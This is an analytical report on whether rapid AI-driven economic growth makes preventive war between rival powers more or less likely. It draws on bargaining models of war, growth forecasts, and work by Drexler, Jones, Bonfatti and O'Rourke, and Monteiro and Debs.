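# Whether rapid economic growth from automation reduces incentives for preventive war between rival powers

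## What preventive war is and how automation could speed up growth

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. Automation by AI could create a new motive for one. Suppose State A and State B are nuclear-armed rivals. State A is stronger today, but State B is a year or two from automating most of its economy, and State A is several years behind. State A could strike State B's data centres and chip factories while it is still stronger. It might also do well by waiting, because if automation multiplies world output, even a small share of that output would make State A richer than it has ever been. But the same growth also increases what State A could lose, and most of the gains may go to State B. The question is whether growth on that scale makes State A more or less inclined to attack.

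In this report, State A is the declining state, whose chance of winning a war is falling, and State B is the rising state. A power shift is the change in those chances over time. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy traced the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their military power is declining and their fear of the consequences. He expected the motive to depend on how fast leaders think the decline will happen, how far behind they expect to end up, and how likely they think a later war is.

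A preemptive attack, unlike a preventive war, is a first strike by a state that believes it is about to be attacked. Governments often confuse the two. Israeli officials called their attack on Iran in June 2025 preemptive, although its aim, to keep Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, fits the definition of preventive war. Writing about AI also confuses them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence, but it describes a preventive war.

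Preemptive and preventive war have different causes. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) compares preemption to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The danger comes from the advantage of moving first, and it exists even if neither man is getting weaker. A declining state may consider preventive war even if it expects no attack, because in Fearon's account it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger.

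### Why war is a puzzle

Many political scientists model the choice between war and peace as bargaining over a pie, the total output or other value that two states divide by agreement or by war. In a simple example, the pie is worth 1 and State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. Fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pie, called the cost of war, and the winner takes the rest. If *d* is 0.2, State A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war, and State B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

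In peace, the two states have the whole pie to divide. State A prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.48 to war. State B prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.32, which leaves less than 0.68 for State A. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives State A between 0.48 and 0.68 to fighting. This is the bargaining range.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) measures the losses from war in this way. If *p* is State A's chance of winning, the range of deals both states prefer to war runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. Its width is always *d*, the share war would destroy, however uneven the balance of power. A weaker state gets a worse deal, but a deal is still possible. Nuclear weapons push *d* towards 1 as long as both arsenals can survive a first strike. If *d* is 0.9, State A would rather take 7 percent of the pie than fight.

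War is a puzzle because it wastes something the two sides could have shared, and their leaders know this beforehand. Fearon's version of the argument requires only three assumptions: that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute is divisible. The third is stronger than it looks, because states can pay each other when the thing itself is hard to divide, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

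Fearon gives two main reasons why states may fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. One is a commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the deal. The other is an information problem, in which each side knows things about its own strength or aims that it has reason to hide or misstate. Preventive war is a commitment problem because a rising state cannot bind itself to keep accepting today's terms. Showing this requires a model with more than one period.

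### How automation could raise growth

In an ordinary economy, a shortage of workers limits growth. A firm can buy more machines, but people have to run them, and each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. AI labour does not have this limit. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, centres the case for very fast growth on the fact that an economy can accumulate AI workers far more easily than human ones. Output pays for more chips and robots, which do more work and raise output again.

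In a textbook model of this loop, machines do all the work and output is proportional to the stock of machines: *Y* = *bK*, where *b* is what one unit of machinery produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a fraction *s* of its output and a fraction *δ* of the machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate *sb* − *δ*. Round numbers for an economy whose capital is worth three years of output are *b* = 1/3, *s* = 0.25 and *δ* = 0.05. With these values, output grows 3.3 percent a year, which is not unusual. To reach 30 percent with the same saving, *b* has to rise to 1.4, so that a machine produces enough to cover its own cost in under nine months. Full automation therefore leads to such rapid growth only if machine labour is also cheap.

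Research by AI could make automation cheaper, adding further feedback loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an economy in which better AI raises output, the added output pays for more computing power for experiments and training, and that computing power produces better AI. The growing economy also generates more data for AI to learn from. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data or capital alone gives only limited growth, but accumulating both drives output to infinity in a finite time. No real economy can reach infinite output, but the result describes superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising until something outside the model stops it. Under such growth, a country with a head start might pull steadily further ahead.

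"Explosive growth" usually means world output growing more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years and grows tenfold in just under nine. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects the world economy to grow 3.2 percent in 2026, according to the Chinese news report *经合组织预测AI热潮将驱动全球经济明年加速* (CFi.CN, 2026). At that rate, output would double every 22 years.

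Tom Davidson used the 30 percent threshold in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and judged growth that fast plausible before 2100. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) summarise the 2023 review's conclusion as roughly even odds of such growth by 2100, if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Both reports relied on growth theory and long-run history, and were written before there was much to observe. They are now useful mainly as the source of the debate's vocabulary.

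Potlogea and Ho extended the argument in 2025 using GATE, Epoch AI's simulation model of automation. In its default runs, growth could pass 20 percent a year once AI was able to do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and it passed 30 percent a year when AI could do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them. They then added three factors that slow growth: developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors unsure how far automation can go, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and still became explosive near full automation.

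The default run also projected that the economy would grow 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It put the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Because the model is so far from observed investment, it is a poor guide to dates. It better supports the more modest point that growth could become very fast well before AI can do everything.

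### Why most economists expect less

The main doubts about rapid growth concern the economy rather than AI's capabilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and accept that standard theory allows explosive growth. They think such growth needs several conditions to hold at the same time. Automation has to be fast and economy-wide, and people have to keep spending heavily on the goods that AI makes cheap. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and automated research has to speed up technological progress.

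The condition about spending reflects what economists call the Baumol effect. As some goods become cheap, spending moves to those that remain scarce, and the scarce goods limit overall growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which makes plentiful work of one kind a poor replacement for scarce work of another. Consider a simplified version of the paper's production function in which labour is the only scarce input. If AI does, for free and without limit, the tasks that now take half of all spending, and every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks, output rises fourfold and then stops growing. This is an enormous but one-time increase in the level of output, and growth afterwards depends on the tasks that AI cannot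 do.

Korinek and colleagues find that research has its own bottleneck in physical tasks, so AI's help with new ideas raises labour productivity by well under one percent by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. They regard this as a lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would ease this bottleneck.

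In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, US output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of their reviewers thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model understated how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

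Actual forecasts are lower. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public, and the median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year. They also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave the scenario an average probability of 14 percent. That probability may be out of date because AI has advanced quickly since the survey, but the 3.5 percent forecast already assumes rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they differ on how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they differ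 on when it will arrive.

People in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. They also cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Over a decade or two, these rates would produce economies of very different sizes.

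| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.4 times today's | Median forecast for the US in Karger and colleagues |
| 4.5% | 16 years | 1.9 times | Middle of the 4–5% baseline in Moll and Imas |
| 15% | 5 years | 8 times | Rate reached by 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | Threshold for explosive growth |

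Little of this is visible yet. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the US Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Furman also sees signs of higher productivity, but calls them debatable and not large.

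State A may still have a preventive motive while growth is low, because the motive depends on what its leaders expect. A government that believes the industry's forecasts may act on them whether or not they are right, while one that trusts the economists may not expect a large shift in power.

### Total output, shares and military power

Total output, each side's share of it, and each side's military power can change separately, but arguments about AI and war often treat "growth" as a single thing. Suppose total output rises from 1 to 10 while State A's share falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. State A's income more than triples, from 0.6 to 2, but it becomes much poorer than its rival, State B. Neither its income nor its share determines its chance of winning a war. That chance might fall a long way if State B turns its wealth into better weapons, or hardly change if both sides keep nuclear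 forces that can survive an attack.

The effect of a larger pie alone depends on how the cost of war grows with it. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction of the pie, so a tenfold larger economy means tenfold larger losses and the bargaining range stays at 0.48 to 0.68. In Fearon's example, two sides with equal chances of winning divide $100, and a war costs each of them a flat $20. War is then worth $30 to each side, and the bargaining range covers $40, or 40 percent of the pie. If the pie grows to $1,000 and the cost stays at $20, the range still covers $40, but that is only 4 percent of the pie. A deal still exists, but there is much less room for misjudgement. Which version fits an automated economy depends on how much of that economy a war would destroy.

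The three quantities affect one another. Powell mentions different rates of economic growth as one possible source of a power shift. The difference matters because two economies that grow tenfold at the same pace and spend similarly on their forces can leave the military balance unchanged. Shares can also affect power. Fearon points out that states often bargain over things that are themselves sources of strength, above all territory, so a concession today weakens the conceding state in every later negotiation. Advanced chips and the plants that make them are probably such sources too. If so, State A could accept a division of output that looks generous in money but requires it to hand over what it needs to defend its share.

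## The case that abundance makes an attack less worthwhile

A state that expects to become very rich may see little point in fighting for a larger share. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference and developed it in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). "Paretotopian" combines "utopian" with "Pareto-preferred", the economists' term for an outcome that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. When two rivals divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. Drexler argues that if AI is about to multiply that stock, both can gain far more from a reasonable share of the growth than from fighting over the division.

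### How a larger pie changes the gamble

Extra wealth usually matters less to people who already have a lot. Drexler models this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

He compares a pie that grows 1.5-fold with one that grows 1,000-fold. Suppose State A and State B each start with 0.5. If the pie grows to 1.5 and they split it equally, each has 0.75. If State A takes 90 percent instead, it has 1.35 and State B has 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. State A has a strong reason to try this, as State B does to resist.

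If the pie grows to 1,000, an equal split gives each side 500. If State A took 90 percent, State B would still have 100, which is 200 times what it has today. Even 0.1 percent of the new pie is worth 1, twice what each side has now. Both sides end up far ahead unless one of them takes practically all of the growth.

In the 2018 talk, Drexler added that "greed brings risk". A state that tries to take nearly everything creates a conflict it could have avoided, and he concluded that it does better to aim for a division that the others consider reasonably fair. He did not say how much risk would be too much, but logarithmic utility gives an answer once one specifies what failure costs. Assume that a failed grab leaves State A with the 0.5 it has today, so that it misses all the growth. Let *G* be the growth factor, the number of times larger the pie becomes, and let *q* be the chance that the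 grab fails. Compared with today, an equal split is worth ln *G* to State A, and 90 percent of the pie is worth ln(0.9*G*/0.5), or ln(1.8*G*). The grab is worth attempting only if

(1 − *q*) × ln(1.8*G*) > ln *G*, which means *q* < ln 1.8 / ln(1.8*G*).

| | Pie grows 1.5-fold | Pie grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's holding after an equal split | 0.75 | 500 |
| State A's holding if it takes 90 percent | 1.35 | 900 |
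| State B's holding if State A takes 90 percent | 0.15 | 100 |
| Utility State A gains from an equal split | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Utility State A gains from 90 percent | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| Greatest risk of failure worth running | 59% | 8% |

With 1.5-fold growth, State A should try to seize 90 percent of the pie even if it is somewhat more likely to fail than to succeed. With 1,000-fold growth, it should try only if it is at least 92 percent sure of success, because an equal split already provides 92 percent of the utility it would get from 90 percent of the pie.

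Few forecasts imply 1,000-fold growth soon. It would take 26 years at 30 percent a year, 49 years at 15 percent and about 280 years at 2.5 percent. But much of the effect appears earlier. Over 15 years, the greatest risk worth running is about 61 percent with annual growth of 2.5 percent, 22 percent with growth of 15 percent, and 13 percent with growth of 30 percent. Even 15 percent growth would make State A much more cautious, if its leaders look 15 years ahead.

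### Other reasons to hold back

Drexler gives further reasons why a larger share might lose its appeal. People can satisfy some wants completely, so the value of extra wealth may fall faster than logarithmic utility implies. Many goods that AI could produce are also non-rival, so one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. If State B's laboratories discover how to cure a disease, State A can use the same knowledge without taking anything from State B. Territory and minerals are rival, but they may make up a smaller part of what people value in a richer world.

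War could also destroy more. Drexler points out that the losses from a conflict, which might include global destruction, could easily outweigh the small benefit of gaining a grossly unequal share. This argument for peace is strongest if war would interrupt the growth itself. A strike on chip factories and power stations, for example, might deprive both sides of years of growth.

These reasons can influence only leaders who see the growth coming. Drexler said in 2018 that serious policy discussion did not yet include the possibility of such abundance. He proposed that unofficial experts from rival countries draft agreements in advance, so that governments would have something to adopt once events had discredited their old assumptions. He suggested that fighting over resources in the South China Sea might look absurd by then. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on LessWrong, recommends spreading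 the view that both sides can gain and making commitments to share the power that comes from AI, so that everyone has less reason to start a war.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

Economists who study risks to life have found a similar effect of wealth. As people get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their lives, but staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones showed that under standard assumptions the value of life may rise faster than consumption, in which case society comes to prefer safety to further growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and says the models that predict it are consistent with the data.

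*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines a technology that could make everyone rich or kill everyone. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, society should continue in this model until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

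How far society should go depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, which is logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the doubling before it. Society then stops after four and a half years, when consumption has grown 57 percent and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4 percent.

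In a richer version of the model, again with a coefficient of 2, even immediate, infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 percent, because utility has a ceiling. Longer life would justify more risk, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year and also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise from about 5 percent to 29 percent.

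The right coefficient for a government is uncertain. Economists often estimate it from how people spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a coefficient above 1 but caution that an individual's preference for steady consumption may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity would accept. It may be an even poorer guide to how much risk a leader would accept if they would survive a war in a bunker or lose office by avoiding one.

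Applying these models to war is an inference, and it changes the relation between risk and growth. In Jones's model, society has to take the risk in order to grow. For a state that expects to share in peaceful growth, war would instead put that growth in danger. But a state that expects its rival to exclude it from the growth, and thinks victory would give it a share, faces a gamble much like the one Jones describes. With logarithmic utility, it might accept a very large risk to become rich.

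### Why a growing state might wait

Expected growth can make people more careful before they are any richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a planner who divides output between consumption and protection against a catastrophe. The planner at first spends everything on consumption, and the danger rises as technology advances, but it falls once the planner is rich enough to give up consumption for safety. If the planner learns that growth will speed up, the future becomes more valuable, which can justify spending more on safety immediately.

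A growing state could reason the same way about war. State B, the rising state, has the better reason to wait. If it fights today, it risks a prosperous future for terms it could improve on later, when it is stronger. State A, the state that might start a preventive war, has less reason to wait. Its income may also be growing, which gives it more to lose from a war now, but every year of delay reduces its chance of winning.

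Treating rivals as a single planner is also a problem. The researcher Carl Shulman raised this objection to earlier work on growth and existential risk, in a comment reproduced in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2020). He pointed out that a society making one collective choice would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in war, and so would have no nuclear arsenals. Real governments keep arsenals because they fear one another, and higher incomes do not necessarily remove that fear.

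In a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Timothy Currie (2026) places two rival teams in Jones's model. Each team chooses how much risk to take in developing AI, and the loser receives a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption. Currie finds that faster growth makes both teams less willing to race. It doesn't change the winner's proportional advantage, but both teams expect to be richer, so they have more reason to want to survive.

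The effect is not strong enough to make the race safe. In one example with closely matched teams, humanity has about a 25 percent chance of surviving, compared with 67 percent if a single planner decides. Currie also finds that a team takes more risk if it starts out poorer, which is worrying if State A falls far behind before growth has made it rich.

Currie suggests the same effect may help explain why violence has declined as societies have grown richer. *The puzzle of war* similarly argues that the rising value societies place on a human life pushes states towards negotiation, although the pressure differs between political regimes. Neither work separates the effect of rising income from that of other changes over the same period, such as nuclear weapons. Currie doubts that the United States could persuade China to stop racing by promising enough growth for everyone. He expects a richer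 shared future to discourage racing only if each side trusts the other not to enslave or destroy it.

### What a failed attack would cost

Under logarithmic utility, growth does not reduce the benefit of a larger share. Ninety percent of any total is 1.8 times as much as 50 percent, so the difference in utility is always ln 1.8, or 0.59, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Drexler acknowledges this in a note and bases his argument on how the choice looks from today's position. He argues that most people living on $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling their income to $200,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year. Logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal, so Drexler takes this preference as evidence that people value outcomes according to their circumstances when they choose.

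That claim about psychology may describe leaders well when they face a single decision about an enormous change, which is the case Drexler specifies. But even at 30 percent growth a year, a 1,000-fold expansion would take 26 years, and governments would make many decisions about war and peace in that time. A leader whose country already had 500 might see 900 much as a leader today with 0.5 would see 0.9. If so, abundance would discourage attacks mainly while most of the growth was still to come.

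The earlier calculation does not depend on this psychological claim, but it assumes that State A loses all the growth if its grab fails. The result changes considerably under other assumptions about failure. In the last two rows of the table, failure kills State A's people, and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

| What failure leaves State A | Coefficient of risk aversion | Greatest risk worth running if the pie grows 1.5-fold | Greatest risk worth running if it grows 1,000-fold |
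|---|---|---|---|
| What it has today | 1 | 59% | 8% |
| What it has today | 2 | 47% | 0.04% |
| 10 percent of the new pie | 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 percent of the new pie | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Nothing, because its people die | 1 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Nothing, because its people die | 2 | 4.5% | 0.006% |

If a defeated state still receives a fixed share of the new wealth, growth has no effect on its willingness to gamble on war, because the payoffs from victory, defeat and peace all rise in the same proportion. A defeated state could realistically receive such a share. Currie notes that by 1980, 35 years after its defeat in the Second World War, Japan's output per person had reached about 77 percent of the American level. A government that expected such generous treatment would have less reason to fear losing.

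If failure means death, growth makes an attack less attractive, but State A should already be very cautious without it. With logarithmic utility, 1,000-fold growth cuts the acceptable risk of death only from 8.4 to 4.4 percent. Between nuclear powers, fear of destruction may therefore provide most of the deterrence, and abundance may add little. With a coefficient of 2, growth has a much larger effect, because 900 is then hardly better than 500, while death is just as bad.

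These figures assume that peace would give State A half of the new pie. If it expected only 0.1 percent, it would still be twice as rich as today, but a successful attack might make it 1,800 times as rich. If failure would return it to its present position, logarithmic utility implies that it should accept up to a 91 percent risk of failure. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it should accept up to 50 percent. If failure means death, these limits fall to 50 percent and 7 percent. A tiny share of a huge pie can therefore satisfy a state that is very averse to risk and expects a devastating war, but it may not satisfy one that thinks it could survive defeat. Drexler says that what matters is a reasonable division of the gains, which is a much stronger condition than both sides becoming richer.

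### Security and power over others

The calculations above count only what wealth adds to consumption, but wealth also pays for weapons. If State A has 100 and State B has 900, State A's people may live very well while their government worries about what State B could do to them. Drexler leaves a full treatment of security outside his essay. He recognises that some people want power over others for its own sake, and calls this "problematic" for his argument. Abundance can let everyone live well even if some stay richer than others, but it cannot give two states power over each other at the same time. He also grants that conflicts over religion, ethnicity and old grievances could continue indefinitely even if competition for resources disappeared.

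He answers the security problem by arguing that defence can be stable even when wealth is very unequal. In the 2018 talk, he described the security dilemma, in which each side keeps arming because the other's supposedly defensive weapons look threatening. Systems that could protect their owner but not attack anyone would offer a way out. State B could then be nine times as rich as State A without endangering it.

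If State B spent 5 percent of its output of 900 on weapons, State A would have to spend 45 percent of its own output to match the 45 that State B spent. For State A to stay safe while also spending only 5 percent, its defences would have to cost no more than a ninth as much as the weapons they stopped. Drexler believes that physics and engineering allow for defensive stability, but he does not describe a system that would achieve it, and in the 2024 essay he says the subject needs further investigation. State A would also need working defences before State B's growth let it afford the weapons, because the prospect of later safety gives a government little reason not to strike now.

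## The case that growth makes an attack more tempting

Growth rarely reaches every country at once. Suppose State A and State B begin with economies of the same size, and State B automates first. If State B grows 30 percent a year and State A 2.5 percent, State A will be 28 percent richer after ten years, but its share of their combined output will have fallen from 50 percent to 8.5 percent. If military power follows output, State A's chance of winning a war is highest at the beginning and falls every year it waits.

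A government that fears State B's later demands may decide to attack while it still can. Faster growth in State B gives that government less time to decide and makes the future it would be fighting over more valuable.

### When the leader attacks

Bonfatti and O'Rourke, in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, work out how fast a rival has to grow before a stronger state would attack it. Their model has a leader, in State A's position, and a follower that is catching up. In each period, both countries choose the size of their armies. The leader then either starts a war or offers the follower a share of that period's pie, and the follower can accept the offer or fight. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two armies combined, and the winner takes the current pie and all later ones. The follower catches up between the first period and the second, after which both economies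 grow at the same rate. Neither country can commit to how later pies will be divided.

The first proposition covers a leader that cannot cut off the follower's trade. The follower then never attacks, because its position is improving. The leader attacks if the follower catches up fast enough. Let *f*₀ be the follower's share of the two countries' combined industrial capacity today, and *f*₁ its share after catching up. In the model these are also its chances of winning a war. The leader attacks if

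*f*₀ < *βγf*₁²

where *β* is the discount factor, which measures how much a state values next period's output relative to this period's, and *γ* is the number by which the pie grows each period. The square appears because the follower has to spend part of what its future strength would bring on the army that provides it.

The leader attacks because the follower cannot offer enough to prevent it. The follower can give up its whole share of today's pie, but if its strength is about to rise steeply, the leader still gains more from a war for all future pies. Bonfatti and O'Rourke call this a pre-emptive war, but it is a preventive one. The thresholds below are for *βγ* = 0.97.

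| Follower's economy today, relative to the leader's | Relative size next period above which the leader attacks | Relative growth required |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 3.3-fold |
| 50% | 142% | 2.8-fold |
| 100% | 255% | 2.5-fold |

The follower has to grow roughly threefold relative to the leader within one period. If the leader grows 2.5 percent a year and the follower 4.5 percent, that takes 57 years, and the two sides would have many chances to adjust their terms. If the follower grows 30 percent a year, it takes less than five years. Ordinary differences in growth therefore give the leader little reason to attack in this model, but explosive growth in one country might give it a reason.

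Growth that both countries share can also make an attack more likely, because a higher *γ* gives later pies more weight. Suppose the follower's economy is a quarter the size of the leader's and the discount factor is 0.7. If the pie doesn't grow, the leader attacks once it expects the follower to reach 115 percent of the leader's size. If the pie grows 30 percent each period, that threshold falls to 88 percent.

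Drexler's calculation reached the opposite conclusion because he assumed that extra wealth matters less to those who already have a lot. Bonfatti and O'Rourke assume that each extra unit of the pie is worth the same however rich a country becomes. Their assumption may suit territory or influence better than consumption, since a government can keep wanting more influence after its people are comfortable.

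War in the model also does unusually little net damage. Bonfatti and O'Rourke prove their result for wars in which the destruction barely exceeds what the two countries save by no longer arming against each other. These wars destroy part of what the countries are fighting over but leave the leader's own economy untouched, whereas a nuclear war would damage that economy too.

### When a dependent follower attacks first

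In the second proposition, the leader can blockade the follower during a war, and either country may attack. The follower needs raw materials for consumer goods and weapons, and it imports more of them as it industrialises. A blockade would leave it with only its domestic supply. Its economy can therefore grow faster than the leader's while its chance of winning a war falls.

The follower's chance of winning depends on the size of its economy relative to the leader's and on its domestic supply of raw materials relative to the value of the pies at stake. It is proportional to the square root of the product of these two ratios. Suppose the follower has a 40 percent chance of winning today. If its relative economic size grows by half while its relative supply of raw materials halves, its chance falls to about 35 percent. If its relative economic size triples while its relative supply of raw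 materials halves, its chance rises to about 49 percent.

Whether war follows depends on the smallest share of today's pie that would keep the follower at peace. That share rises if the follower expects to become weaker, if it has to pay for an army for another period, or if a later blockade would hurt its consumers more than one now. The follower attacks if the minimum share is more than the whole pie. If the minimum share is below zero, the follower would stay at peace even with no share, but the leader attacks because keeping the whole pie does not make up for its expected decline.

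In the model, if a follower's import dependence grows at least as fast as its relative economic size, the result is either peace or an attack by the follower. If its relative size grows faster, the result is peace or an attack by either side. The follower may attack even while its military power is rising, because a blockade would also do increasing harm to its consumers.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke extend the model in two ways relevant to AI. In the first, a follower may seize a region rich in the materials it lacks, even if it knows this will provoke the leader into war. In the second, a leader may benefit from giving up its ability to blockade if the follower is becoming dependent quickly but catching up slowly. The leader would never do this if the follower were catching up very fast, because it would expect to fight and would want the blockade.

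Advanced chips could serve as the raw materials of an automated economy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a large share of them come from Taiwan, whose status is disputed. A state that ran more of its economy on imported chips could become both richer and easier to defeat. Chips differ from raw materials such as oil, however, because a country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has.

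Bonfatti and O'Rourke do not claim that import dependence alone explains any war. They consider Japan's 1941 attack on the Western powers the closest fit to their theory, and they think wars between leading powers are too rare to test it statistically. Their model treats each country as a single rational actor, though they acknowledge that honour, prejudice and overconfidence influenced the leaders they discuss.

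### When a stronger state holds its rival back

The leader in that model uses its blockade only in wartime. A strong state can also slow a rival's growth in peacetime by withholding supplies or closing markets. Monteiro and Debs (2018) show in *An Economic Theory of War* how this can lead to war. They doubt that fear of decline explains many wars, because large, rapid economic shifts have been very rare. Explosive growth in one country would be such a shift, but their own theory does not depend on one.

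In their model, a weaker state invests in its economy, and a stronger state then uses its power to claim part of the results. The stronger state cannot commit to taking less. The weaker state expects this and invests too little, so the two states lose output they could have shared in peacetime. Winning a war would free the weaker state to invest fully. If the lost output exceeds their combined losses from a war, no deal can satisfy both states, and either may start the war.

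Suppose an investment of *I* produces 2√*I*. The best investment is 1, which produces 2 and leaves a surplus of 1. If the weaker state has a chance *p* of winning a war, it can expect to keep only that fraction of any extra output, so it invests *p*². Under peace, the surplus is then 2*p* − *p*², which is (1 − *p*)² less than the best possible. The table applies Monteiro and Debs's condition for war in a two-period game with a discount factor of 0.9. Both columns on the right are percentages of the best possible surplus.

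| Weaker state's later chance of winning | Surplus wasted in peace | Combined cost of war per period below which war occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 75% | 6% | 3% |

The weakest state is the most likely to end up at war, even though it will probably lose. It gets little from peace because it cannot threaten war effectively, so it has more to gain from escaping that peace. For the same reason, a rising state may fight before it has grown strong. The abundance argument gives State B a good reason to wait only if State A lets it grow.

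In this example, if automation doubles what a given investment produces, the surplus wasted in peace quadruples. Monteiro and Debs treat the cost of war as a fixed amount, so war becomes more likely. If the cost of war also quadrupled, the temptation would stay the same. Fearon and Powell also differed on whether to measure the cost of war as a fixed amount or as one that grows with the stakes.

Monteiro and Debs then assume that the weaker state's income adds to its military power, which gives the stronger state a further reason to limit the weaker state's growth. That growth would increase total output, but it could leave the stronger state with less because its share would fall. The expectation of war can also be self-fulfilling. If the stronger state expects a war, it takes what it can from the weaker state, which then invests less, and the lost output makes war worthwhile.

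Two conditions make such a war less likely. Trade institutions can increase the harm a strong state does to itself by singling out a rival, and a weaker state with its own sphere of influence has less need of supplies that the stronger state controls. In 2018, Monteiro and Debs concluded that economic relations between the United States and China would continue to favor peace as long as American restrictions on Chinese trade also hurt the United States. They expected this mainly because China belonged to the World Trade Organization. American controls on exports of advanced AI chips strain that condition because they restrict supplies that growth from automation depends on.

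### What might lead a state to attack over AGI

These models describe economies in general. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the preventive motive to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. They take rapid progress towards AGI as given and study its political consequences. The policy research organisation RAND published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

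Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the RAND version at length in his newsletter. According to the passages in Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the framework has four variables:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect, including how large, fast and lasting it will be;
- how well the available preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

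Faster growth most directly affects the power shift that governments expect. A government might foresee an enormous shift and still hold back because it thinks an attack would delay its rival by only a few months or lead to nuclear war, or because it expects its rival to behave tolerably after becoming stronger. An attack becomes likely only when several of these judgements favour it at once. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might risk an attack if they expected a permanent shift that left them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and also believed that force could prevent it without a general war.

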